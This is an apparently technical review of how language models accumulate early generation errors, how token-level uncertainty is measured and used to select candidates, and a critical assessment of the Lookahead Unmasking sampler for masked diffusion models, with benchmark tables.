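# Using a language model's own uncertainty to catch early errors during generation

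## How early mistakes arise and how a model's uncertainty is measured

A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step, it uses the prompt and the text written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities. A long answer takes thousands of draws. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so a wrong digit in the second line of a calculation can spoil every line below it.

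One way to guard against early errors is to train a second model that grades the output as it is generated. Another way, which takes less compute, is to use the probabilities that the first model already assigns to possible next tokens. The model is uncertain, in the statistical sense, when these probabilities are spread over many tokens instead of concentrated on one. Several methods combine this uncertainty over a whole output, or over the part generated so far, and keep the least uncertain candidates. They assume that low uncertainty goes together with correctness. How well this assumption holds depends partly on how errors arise and partly on which candidates are compared.

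### Two ways of generating text

Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token at a time. The probability of an output y₁, …, y_L for a prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The program draws y₁ from the first factor, puts it into the second, draws y₂, and so on. It never changes an earlier token. The model can write that it has made a mistake and start over, but the faulty passage stays in the context.

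A masked diffusion model starts instead from a sequence of all masks, or blanks. At each step, as *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) describes, the model predicts a distribution for every masked position at once, samples a token for each, keeps some of these tokens and masks the rest again. The order in which positions are revealed, called the unmasking order, usually follows the model's own probabilities. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) explains that the sampler typically reveals several positions per step. The end of a sentence can therefore appear before its middle.

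Revealing several tokens at once can cause a kind of error that left-to-right models do not make. Suppose two neighboring blanks should hold a city's name, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model gives "New" and "Los" half the probability each at the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" half each at the second. Since the sampler draws the two tokens independently, half of all draws produce "New Angeles" or "Los York". *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) adds that standard samplers keep such a mismatch even when later context reveals it. Training also doesn't teach the model to correct wrong tokens, because the partly masked training texts contain only correct tokens and masks.

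Allowing a model to overwrite its own tokens does not ensure that it corrects its errors. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new sampler on LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. The sampler predicts every position afresh at each step and keeps the predictions with the highest token confidence, the probability of the top token. On the unmodified model, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 55.3% to 48.0%. A separate test suggests why. At positions where the model's top choice had been wrong and was now visible, the model predicted the same wrong token 70.1% of the time and the right one only 9.2% of the time. A short round of extra training on the model's own errors changed those figures to 17.0% and 50.2%, and GSM8K accuracy with the new sampler rose to 68.3%. The tendency to repeat visible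 errors thus seems to be something that training creates and can largely remove. Without such extra training, a model's confidence in a token already in the text is weak evidence that the token is right.

### How errors accumulate

The simplest account of error accumulation assumes that every step fails with the same probability e, independently of the others. An output of L steps is then free of error with probability (1 − e)^L. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a 100-token output with a 1% error rate per token is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. The paper traces this reasoning to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to argue that autoregressive models are doomed on long outputs.

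Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. A model has a 50% chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps successfully. This is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 steps at 0.1%, so small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. In their test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula requires an error rate of about one in ten thousand per step.

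Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes constant accuracy, independent steps, and a model that never corrects itself. All three assumptions are false, and they bias the formula's result in different directions.

Steps differ in risk, to begin with. Arbuzov and colleagues collect evidence that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. The rest follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already established. They propose replacing the single error rate by two, one for k key tokens and a much lower one for the other n − k:

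P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If k grows more slowly than the length n, reliability falls much more gradually than LeCun's argument implies. This claim combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured k and the two rates together on one benchmark, but it is consistent with the fact that models write long, coherent texts.

Errors also make later errors more likely, so results are worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with integers. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running sum. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the length of the history but not with the errors in it. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched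 on, meaning that they write out extended reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. However, their reasoning from earlier turns drops out of the context and they work on each turn more or less from scratch, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle a mistake in the middle of one continuous chain of reasoning.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough model of how quickly such feedback could add up. If each earlier error raises the later failure probability by a factor c, a starting rate q becomes about q(1 + c)^(t−1) at step t. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the failure rate at step 50 is about 0.11. The model is meant to aid intuition and was not fitted to data.

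*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about errors inside a single chain. The researchers sampled 64 traces, the full sequences of reasoning tokens that precede an answer, for each of 60 competition problems. They then cut each trace at the first "Alternatively" and made the model answer from that opening alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, and the gap appeared for both easy and hard questions.

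That is a correlation, so they also ran an intervention. They took the closing summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announce the answer, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, and used the passage as the first step of a new trace. Accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was 94.8% with the correct passage and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B went from 71.4% to 37.0%. The test is harsh because a nearly finished solution with a wrong result is much more misleading than an ordinary mistake. On the same group's benchmark of flawed first steps, the accuracy of eight models fell by at most 11.4%.

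An earlier error can still influence a model that has been told about it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put whole failed solutions into the context of 11 models and found that performance typically dropped by 10 to 20%. New solutions to an arithmetic puzzle stayed structurally close to the failed draft, even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong. The size of the drop varied widely by model. On hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%. These results suggest that, at least for the weaker models, it is better to discard a bad beginning than to keep it and label it as wrong.

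Models do sometimes recover from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model reaches the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recover two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. The recovery rate is still low, at 23.0% on a set of visual puzzles, whereas traces with no detected failure end correctly 96 to 99% of the time. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples new continuations from the last valid segment before a failure. For some failures, at least one new continuation reaches the correct answer. Selection methods are designed for these cases, where the model can solve the problem but happened to sample a continuation that failed.

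### A checker that resets mistakes

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) works out what an ideal checker could contribute. It defines drift as the distance between the text generated so far and a reference text, and counts an output as acceptable if its drift stays within a set tolerance. An output that has already drifted has used up part of that tolerance, so tokens that would have been harmless after a clean beginning now push it over the limit. Majumdar derives an upper bound on the probability of an acceptable output. The bound falls exponentially with length, and the extra risk from drift lowers it further.

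If a checker inspects the text at intervals and replaces any deviation it finds with text that has no drift, the extra risk builds up only until the next inspection, and the bound falls more slowly. New errors still occur at the same underlying rate, because the checker removes only their after-effects.

The checker in this result is an oracle that never worsens the drift and always has a correct beginning to replace a bad one. The result concerns an upper limit on success, so it does not guarantee any particular increase in actual success. The framework also assumes that later tokens never reduce an earlier deviation, which fits poorly with the recoveries just described. Majumdar discusses when something like the oracle could exist. In code, correctness at one point depends mostly on nearby constraints, such as matching brackets and types, which a program can check on a partial text. A poem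 is harder to check partway through because whether a line works depends on lines that have not been written yet.

A toy problem in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how many generator calls an ideal checker could avoid. A generator emits D random bits, and the only acceptable output is all zeros. With a checker that looks only at finished strings, producing an acceptable output takes about 2^D · D calls on average. A perfect checker of partial strings rejects each wrong bit immediately, which reduces the average to 2D. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

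A model's own uncertainty is much less useful than this oracle. It can flag correct text and miss errors. When it leads the system to reject a partial output, the only available replacement is another sample from the same model.

### Measuring uncertainty

The basic measures all start from the probabilities of the possible tokens at one position, written in descending order as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.

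Entropy is the spread of the distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Token confidence is simply p₁. The margin is the lead of the top token over the runner-up, p₁ − p₂. High entropy means uncertainty, as does low token confidence or a low margin. Here are all three for a vocabulary of three tokens, where the largest possible entropy is 1.10 nats:

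| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Token confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

All the measures separate the first row from the second, but the third row shows that the choice of measure can matter. It is less uncertain than the second row by entropy, because one token has almost no probability, but the most uncertain of the three by margin, because its two most likely tokens are almost tied.

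Many papers use logarithmic versions of these measures. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares negative entropy, log p₁, the logit gap and self-certainty. The logit gap is log p₁ − log p_k, where k is the rank of a less likely token; the paper uses k = 20. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from uniform.

Judging a whole output requires combining hundreds or thousands of such numbers into one, a sequence-level uncertainty. This is usually an average over some set of positions, which may be the entire output, its last few hundred tokens or only the final answer. But an average can barely change when a single token is highly uncertain, even if that token is where the solution went wrong. For example, if 200 tokens have an entropy of 0.112 each, replacing one with a token whose entropy is 1.09 raises the mean only to 0.117.

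Average certainty also depends on things unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues find that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models they examined, and that the later pieces of a word get higher certainty than its first piece. An answer full of formulas can therefore look more certain than an answer in prose, even if it is no more likely to be correct.

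Language models train on human text but must continue their own text during generation, a mismatch called *exposure bias*. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) finds that perplexity, a standard measure based on average per-token probabilities, tracks the average error per step but largely does not capture the errors that accumulate through this mismatch.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's distribution is, not whether its output is correct. It is high where five synonyms would do equally well, though none would be a mistake, and low for a false claim that the training text repeated often enough. A mistake can also lower the uncertainty that follows it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that the entropy of models' answers drops once the context contains an answer, even a wrong one. A method that looks for low uncertainty across a whole trace may therefore favor traces that contain an early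 error and stay consistent with it. Wrong outputs or steps with low uncertainty are called *confident errors*, and they are the main threat to every method that uses a model's uncertainty to catch mistakes.

### Choosing among candidates

There are four standard ways to use a score. The verifier, which produces the score, can be a set of software tests or a separately trained model. In the methods considered here, it is usually the generator's own uncertainty with the sign reversed.

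*Best-of-N* generates N complete outputs, scores each one and returns the highest.

*Majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, samples many traces, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most frequent answer. It needs no score. A weighted version gives more weight to traces with better scores, but it can choose a wrong answer even when the scores rank the traces perfectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four traces give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and a fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. Best-of-N would pick the right answer, but the wrong one wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

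*Importance sampling* uses samples from one distribution to learn about another, called the target. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this to text in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. Their target is proportional to P(y)·V(y)^α, where P is the model's own probability for an output y, V is the verifier's estimate that y is correct, and α sets how much to trust the verifier. Since the outputs are sampled from P, their weights are proportional to V(y)^α, which makes weighted voting a case of importance sampling. If V were the true probability of being correct and α were 1, the weighted samples would represent the model's outputs given that they are correct.

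*Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the same idea during generation. The program generates several partial outputs in parallel. At set intervals, it weights them, makes extra copies of those with high weights, drops those with low weights, and continues from the ones that remain. Beam search is a related but cruder method that deterministically keeps the top few.

Fadeeva and colleagues point out that scoring finished outputs and scoring partial ones fail in different ways. Scoring finished outputs cannot help if the model never produced a correct candidate. Scoring partial outputs can steer the model toward one, but a noisy verifier will also steer it wrong, and aggressive pruning may leave only candidates that share the same mistake. Uncertainty scores could therefore help most early in generation, when there is the least text to base them on.

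### What a verifier must achieve

Generating a correct answer among many candidates is often easier than selecting it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) illustrates this with samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the MATH benchmark. With enough samples, 98% of the problems have at least one correct candidate, but majority voting over the same samples levels off near 43% accuracy.

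How good must a verifier be to close such a gap? Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct, and the verifier accepts wrong candidates at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. An accepted candidate is then correct with probability

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.3, b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 0.77, compared with 0.3 for a random candidate. If a rises to 0.8, the probability becomes 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30, so accepted answers are no more likely to be correct than random candidates, even though the verifier still accepts four out of five correct answers. Acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct by (1 − b)/a, so a verifier helps only if it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

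Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that wrongly accepted candidates limit the success rate best-of-N can reach, while wrongly rejected ones only slow the approach to that limit. Iyengar gives the exact success rate for each number of candidates when a program picks at random among the accepted ones and fails if there are none. In the example with a = 0.1, the success rate is 0.65 with 5 candidates and 0.76 with 10, and it never passes 0.77. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already made the general point that more sampling cannot remove a verifier's false positives. Trained verifiers have false positives too. One process reward model (a model trained to grade single reasoning steps) that Agrawal and colleagues list accepts about 69% of wrong steps.

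The formula also shows why selection works poorly on hard questions. With the same a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, if only 2% of the candidates are correct, an accepted candidate is right just 14% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in practice, with false positives making up a larger share of accepted solutions on questions that needed more samples before one passed. Difficulty also varies a great deal within a benchmark. The Llama model's average success rate on MATH problems is 27% per attempt. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce a correct candidate for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

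Best-of-N by uncertainty selects the least uncertain candidate instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Iyengar's analysis also covers this case. As the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores, which for an uncertainty score means the least uncertain outputs. If many of these are confident errors, drawing more candidates only makes it more likely that an error is selected.

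### Ranking answers and ranking questions

For choosing among candidates, what matters is mostly whether a model's confidence scores discriminate between right and wrong answers, not whether they are calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two properties. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. It discriminates, or ranks well, if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help you choose between answers. If a model instead gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8, it is badly calibrated, but picking the highest-scoring candidate always gives you a right answer when there is one.

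The AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC can be high when answers to different questions are pooled, even if uncertainty doesn't help select among answers to the same question. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model always answers one correctly with low uncertainty and the other wrongly with high uncertainty. The AUROC over all the answers is a perfect 1. But accuracy stays at 50% whichever candidates are kept, because the candidates for each question are either all right or all wrong.

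Zhou and colleagues give a less extreme example with two questions, one with nine correct answers out of ten and the other with one out of ten. Every answer to the easier question scores one and every answer to the harder question scores zero. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, which is no better than chance. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves the general case. Among all scores that depend only on the question, the one that follows the question's true success rate has the best possible AUROC between questions. But it gives no gain when used to select an answer, because all candidates for a question tie and the choice among them is random.

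Uncertainty scores reflect differences between questions as well as differences between answers to the same question, and Zhou and colleagues measured how well the scores identify correct answers in each case. They sampled many answers from five open models on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged each certainty measure over the complete response. The logit gap favored the correct answer in 58% of pairs from the same question and 80% of pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because about 99% of all pairs came from different questions. A pooled AUROC alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether a score can pick the correct answer from several candidates for the same question.

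Entropy did worse than the logit gap, with an AUROC within questions of 0.532 against 0.615, averaged over models with each question counting equally. Results varied widely between models. Entropy reached 0.666 in Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, while no measure did much better than chance in GPT-OSS-20B. The logit gap scored higher when ranking questions by success rate (0.740) than it did within questions, partly because of questions that a model always or never gets right. When Zhou and colleagues dropped those questions, the score fell to 0.666, and its lead over the score within questions was no longer statistically clear.

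A separate verifier seems to lose less predictive power than an uncertainty signal when the comparison narrows to a single problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Iyengar reports an AUROC of 0.79 for verifier scores across all tasks pooled together and 0.75 within a task. The comparison with Zhou's figures is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that the weakness within questions comes more from the uncertainty signal than from the difficulty of selection itself.

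Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 or so tokens of a response indicate the question's difficulty nearly as well as the whole response does. But short openings were close to chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, and the signal that did exist was mainly near the end of the response, which makes it hard to catch mistakes early.

Zhou and colleagues used a model's certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to sample for each question. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point. They then weighted the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which raised accuracy by about one point over plain majority voting, with gains in four of the five models.

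## Choosing the next tokens by the uncertainty they leave behind (Lookahead Unmasking)

A masked diffusion model can fill its blanks in any order, and the order can determine whether the answer is correct. Most samplers are greedy. At each step they fill the blanks where the model is most certain, without accounting for how the new tokens will affect the remaining blanks.

*Improving Sampling for Masked Diffusion Models via Information Gain* (Yang, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks where greedy sampling fails. In one, the model has to write an equation a × b = c, with the factors in decimal and the product in binary. A binary digit has only two possible values, so the model is less uncertain about the digits of c than about those of a and b. A greedy sampler started with the product 73.2% of the time, and the model then had to find factors for it, which is much harder than multiplying.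 In the other task, the model judges whether an arithmetic statement is true, with blanks for its reasoning followed by a blank for yes or no. Greedy samplers tend to fill in the answer before the reasoning, and they got 66 to 73% of the judgments right, compared with 90% when the blanks were filled from left to right.

Lookahead Unmasking, or LookUM, instead judges a choice of tokens by how uncertain the model is afterwards. It needs no extra training or separate reward model. The method dates from November 2025, and its developers presented a later version, *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Reliable Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

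### How the method works

At each step, LookUM does the following:

1. It ranks the masked positions by the model's certainty and puts the top few into a pool. The standard pool size is five.
2. It draws k sets of positions from the pool. In the main experiments k is 2, and each set has two positions.
3. It fills each set with tokens from the model's current predictions, which gives k different partial texts, or paths.
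4. It runs the model once on each partial text to get new predictions.
5. It averages the entropy of these predictions over the sequence and reverses the sign. The result is the text's score, r.
6. It picks one of the texts at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), and continues from there.

The last step is a form of importance sampling. Its target has the same form as the one Fadeeva and colleagues use, but with exp(r/λ) in place of the verifier's estimate of correctness. The constant λ sets how strongly the score r affects the choice. With λ = 0.1, lowering a text's average entropy by 0.1 nats makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

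Each path takes one run of the model per step, so LookUM with two or three paths needs two to three times the computation of greedy unmasking. The waiting time may rise less, because a chip can process the paths in parallel. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) measured this for a related technique that tries several lengths for a gap in a text, and found that trying nine lengths took 1.76 times as long as trying one.

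This kind of lookahead suits diffusion models because a single run predicts tokens for all the blanks. An autoregressive model predicts only the next token, as Yang and colleagues point out, so it would have to write out whole continuations to get comparable information.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has produced "17 + 28 = 4_, which is an ___ number" and fills in the blanks one at a time. (The probabilities here are invented.) For the missing digit, the model gives 5 a probability of 0.5 and five other digits 0.1 each, for an entropy of 1.50 nats. For the missing word, it gives "even" 0.6 and "odd" 0.4, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. A greedy sampler fills in the word first and writes "even", which is wrong.

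LookUM tries both options. With "even" in place, the digit remains uncertain, because the sum points to 5 but the word points to an even digit. Say its entropy is now 1.28. With 5 in place, "odd" gets a probability of 0.98, and the entropy of the word falls to 0.10. LookUM therefore favors revealing the digit first, and the resulting sentence is correct.

Suppose the sampler had instead drawn 6 for the digit. The model would then give "even" a probability of 0.98, and the remaining entropy would again be 0.10. The score measures how well the rest of the text fits the new token, and a wrong token can have a consistent continuation.

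### Do errors raise later uncertainty?

LookUM can avoid an error only if the error makes the model less certain about the remaining tokens. Its developers tested whether errors do this in subtraction, addition and multiplication, using 2,000 two-number problems for each and outputs of only eight tokens. They had GPT-4o put mistakes into the calculations, then compared the diffusion model's later entropy with and without the mistakes. The mistakes raised mean later entropy from 0.24 to 1.69 for subtraction, from 0.53 to 1.82 for addition and from 0.30 to 1.61 for multiplication.

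These differences are large, and they don't come from some questions being harder than others, since the correct and faulty texts concern the same problems. But GPT-4o inserted the errors, and it was free to choose mistakes that the diffusion model would almost never make. An improbable token is likely to disturb the model's later predictions whether or not it is wrong. The model's own mistakes may disturb them less, because it gave those tokens a fairly high probability. Yu and colleagues' test of LLaDA-8B supports this concern, since the model usually repeated its own visible errors. Confident wrong digits in long addition may also raise entropy only slightly or not at all. A better test would collect the model's own errors and measure what share of them raise later entropy at all, which a difference in means can't show.

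GPT-4o also counted mistakes sentence by sentence in LLaDA-8B's ordinary answers, and LookUM reduced the rate of these local errors. This test is closer to real use than the one with planted mistakes. However, GPT-4o graded sentences, not unmasking steps, so we can't tell from this count whether LookUM prevented early errors in particular or simply produced fewer errors overall.

### Results on six benchmarks

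The main comparison in the paper's November 2025 version uses LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, which is the same model with additional reinforcement learning. The benchmarks are MBPP and HumanEval (short Python programs), GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and Sudoku. Each model generated outputs of 128 and 256 tokens, at two tokens per step.

LookUM was compared with five baselines. Three are greedy samplers that use token confidence, margin or entropy. The other two are PC-Sampler, which adjusts confidence for a token's position and general frequency, and ReMDM, which masks low-confidence tokens again and regenerates them. The table gives percent accuracy for the greedy confidence sampler, the best baseline in each cell, and LookUM.

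| Benchmark and length | LLaDA-8B: confidence | LLaDA-8B: best baseline | LLaDA-8B: LookUM | LLaDA-1.5: confidence | LLaDA-1.5: best baseline | LLaDA-1.5: LookUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 128 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| MBPP, 256 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 43.6 |
| HumanEval, 128 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval, 256 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 35.9 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 33.5 |
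| GSM8K, 128 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, 256 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| MATH500, 128 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| MATH500, 256 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| Countdown, 128 | 20.3 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 25.4 | 27.3 |
| Countdown, 256 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| Sudoku, 128 | 1.4 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
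| Sudoku, 256 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |

LookUM's advantage depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with. Averaged over all 24 cells, it is 5.3 points ahead of plain confidence and 3.2 points ahead of margin, which has the highest average of the five baselines on both models. It is only about 1.5 points ahead of the best baseline in each cell, though that is a strict standard because nobody knows in advance which baseline will win. On HumanEval at length 128, the 8-point gain the developers highlight for LLaDA-8B is over confidence, 27.4% against 19.5%. Margin scores 25.6%, so LookUM's lead over it is three of the benchmark's 164 problems.

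LookUM scores below the best baseline in three cells. Two of the gaps are about a point or less, but on Countdown at length 256 with LLaDA-1.5, it scores 17.9% against 23.4% for plain confidence. The gains on MATH500 are all below one point, at most four of 500 problems, which is too little to rule out chance. The best evidence for LookUM comes from GSM8K and MBPP, where it beats every baseline on both models and at both lengths.

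On Sudoku, confidence, margin, entropy and ReMDM have exactly the same scores on LLaDA-8B as on LLaDA-1.5, at both lengths. That is unlikely for two models with different weights, so the table may repeat one set of results.

The developers also argue that LookUM can partly replace reinforcement learning. LLaDA-8B with LookUM beats LLaDA-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, using plain confidence in 8 of the 12 cells, but it is almost ten points behind on MBPP at length 128. LookUM also improves LLaDA-1.5 in most cells, so lookahead is still useful after reinforcement learning.

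### Is lookahead worth the extra computation?

None of the greedy baselines was given as much compute as LookUM. A greedy sampler could use the same amount by revealing one token per step instead of two. This doubles the number of model runs, as a second path does, and removes the risk of drawing two incompatible tokens at once.

Yang and colleagues report such a comparison on three other diffusion models. They tested an adapted LookUM against their own method, the Info-Gain Sampler. Their version keeps the score, which is the average entropy over the positions still masked, but omits the importance sampling, so it tests LookUM's central idea more than the exact method. The table shows average accuracy in percent, over six benchmarks for Dream-7B and four for the other two models.

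| Sampler | Dream-7B, 2 tokens per step | Dream-7B, 1 token | SDAR-8B, 2 tokens | SDAR-8B, 1 token | TraDo-8B, 2 tokens | TraDo-8B, 1 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.5 | 55.9 | 32.1 | 51.9 | 29.3 | 51.9 |
| LookUM (adapted) | 50.3 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 54.6 | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| Info-Gain | 53.4 | 62.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

At the same number of tokens per step, LookUM beats confidence-based unmasking on all three models, so its advantage isn't limited to LLaDA. But on average, confidence at one token per step beats LookUM at two tokens per step on every model, even though the lookahead probably used more computation. On GSM8K, two-token LookUM is still well ahead of one-token confidence for SDAR-8B (75.3% against 67.9%) and TraDo-8B (79.8% against 64.5%), while on MATH500 it is behind for both. Someone with twice the computing budget should probably first try unmasking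 fewer tokens per step by confidence, and consider lookahead if that isn't enough.

LookUM also did worse than choosing tokens by confidence in some tests at equal speed. On Sudoku with Dream-7B, it scored about 3 to 4 points lower at both speeds. With SDAR-8B at one token per step, it scored 38.2% on HumanEval, against 42.1% for confidence, and 39.8% on MBPP, against 46.2%. Its programs were worse even though it reduced uncertainty as designed. Over the four benchmarks together, its total entropy during generation was less than half that of confidence (53.7 against 117.4).

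### Why more paths stop helping

The developers tried up to 64 paths with LLaDA. Accuracy on GSM8K rose up to four paths and then leveled off. On MATH500, it peaked at two paths and then fell slightly. They interpret this to mean that the score finds good paths quickly, so an exhaustive search is unnecessary.

The small pool may be part of the explanation. Five positions form only ten different pairs, so extra paths from the same partial text soon repeat pairs the sampler has already tried. This could explain a plateau, but not a decline.

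Confident errors could explain both. Imagine that each candidate is correct with probability 0.60, contains an error that raises later entropy with probability 0.35, and contains a confident error with probability 0.05. Suppose also that confident errors leave the lowest entropy of all, and that the sampler always takes the candidate with the lowest entropy. It then succeeds if there is no confident error among the k candidates and at least one of them is correct, which has the probability

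0.95^k − 0.35^k

This gives 60% for one candidate, 78% for two, 81% for three and 80% for four, but only 66% for eight. The first few extra candidates help the sampler avoid visible errors. After that, few visible errors are left, and each new candidate adds another chance of choosing a confident error. The real decline on MATH500 is much gentler, so confident errors there must be rarer or rank first less reliably. The decline is also small enough to be partly noise.

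*Predict, Don't Iterate* shows a similar pattern in a setting where the quality of the candidates is known. With LLaDA-8B-Base, accuracy was 66.0% with one candidate length for the gap, 71.5% with three, and 70.1% with nine. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 66.0% to 78.3% to 84.0%. Going from three candidates to nine therefore made a correct answer available for more problems, but the selection rule didn't pick correct answers more often. If the same holds for LookUM, a better way of scoring paths would help more than adding paths.

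### Which parts matter

The developers tested LookUM on outputs of 128 tokens, replacing one part of the method at a time. The first row is their reference version, which builds the pool by margin and scores each path by average negative entropy.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 72.3 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| Pool by token confidence | 72.1 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
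| Pool by entropy | 72.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Pool by a certainty threshold | 72.6 | 26.4 | 19.5 |
| Score by average confidence | 71.0 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.7 | 29.0 | 23.1 |

The certainty measure used to rank positions for the pool makes little difference, except perhaps on Countdown. Admitting every position above a fixed threshold is riskier, because it gives the best result on GSM8K but by far the worst on Countdown.

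Scoring by entropy works slightly better than scoring by confidence on all three benchmarks. The developers attribute this to entropy reflecting the whole distribution and not just the top token. The differences are about one point, so they are weak evidence for preferring entropy.

The sampling method matters more. The reference version uses nested importance sampling, which weights the candidates at each step by their current score. The sequential Monte Carlo version weights each partial text by how much its score has changed since the last step. This version is about 8 points worse on Countdown, slightly worse on GSM8K and slightly better on MATH500. The developers suggest that immediate feedback from current scores works best when the correctness of each step is largely independent of the others, as in Countdown.

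I would not read much into the smaller differences, however.

LookUM scores 31.3% on Countdown in this table and 25.4% in the main comparison, although both use the same output length and nearly the same settings. That gap is larger than most of the gains over the baselines.

### Comparison with a trained reward model

The developers report that the entropy score worked better than a trained reward model. They tested this on GSM8K and MATH500, with 1, 4 and 16 paths, by replacing the entropy score with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics. At each step, the reward model graded the diffusion model's current guess at the complete text.

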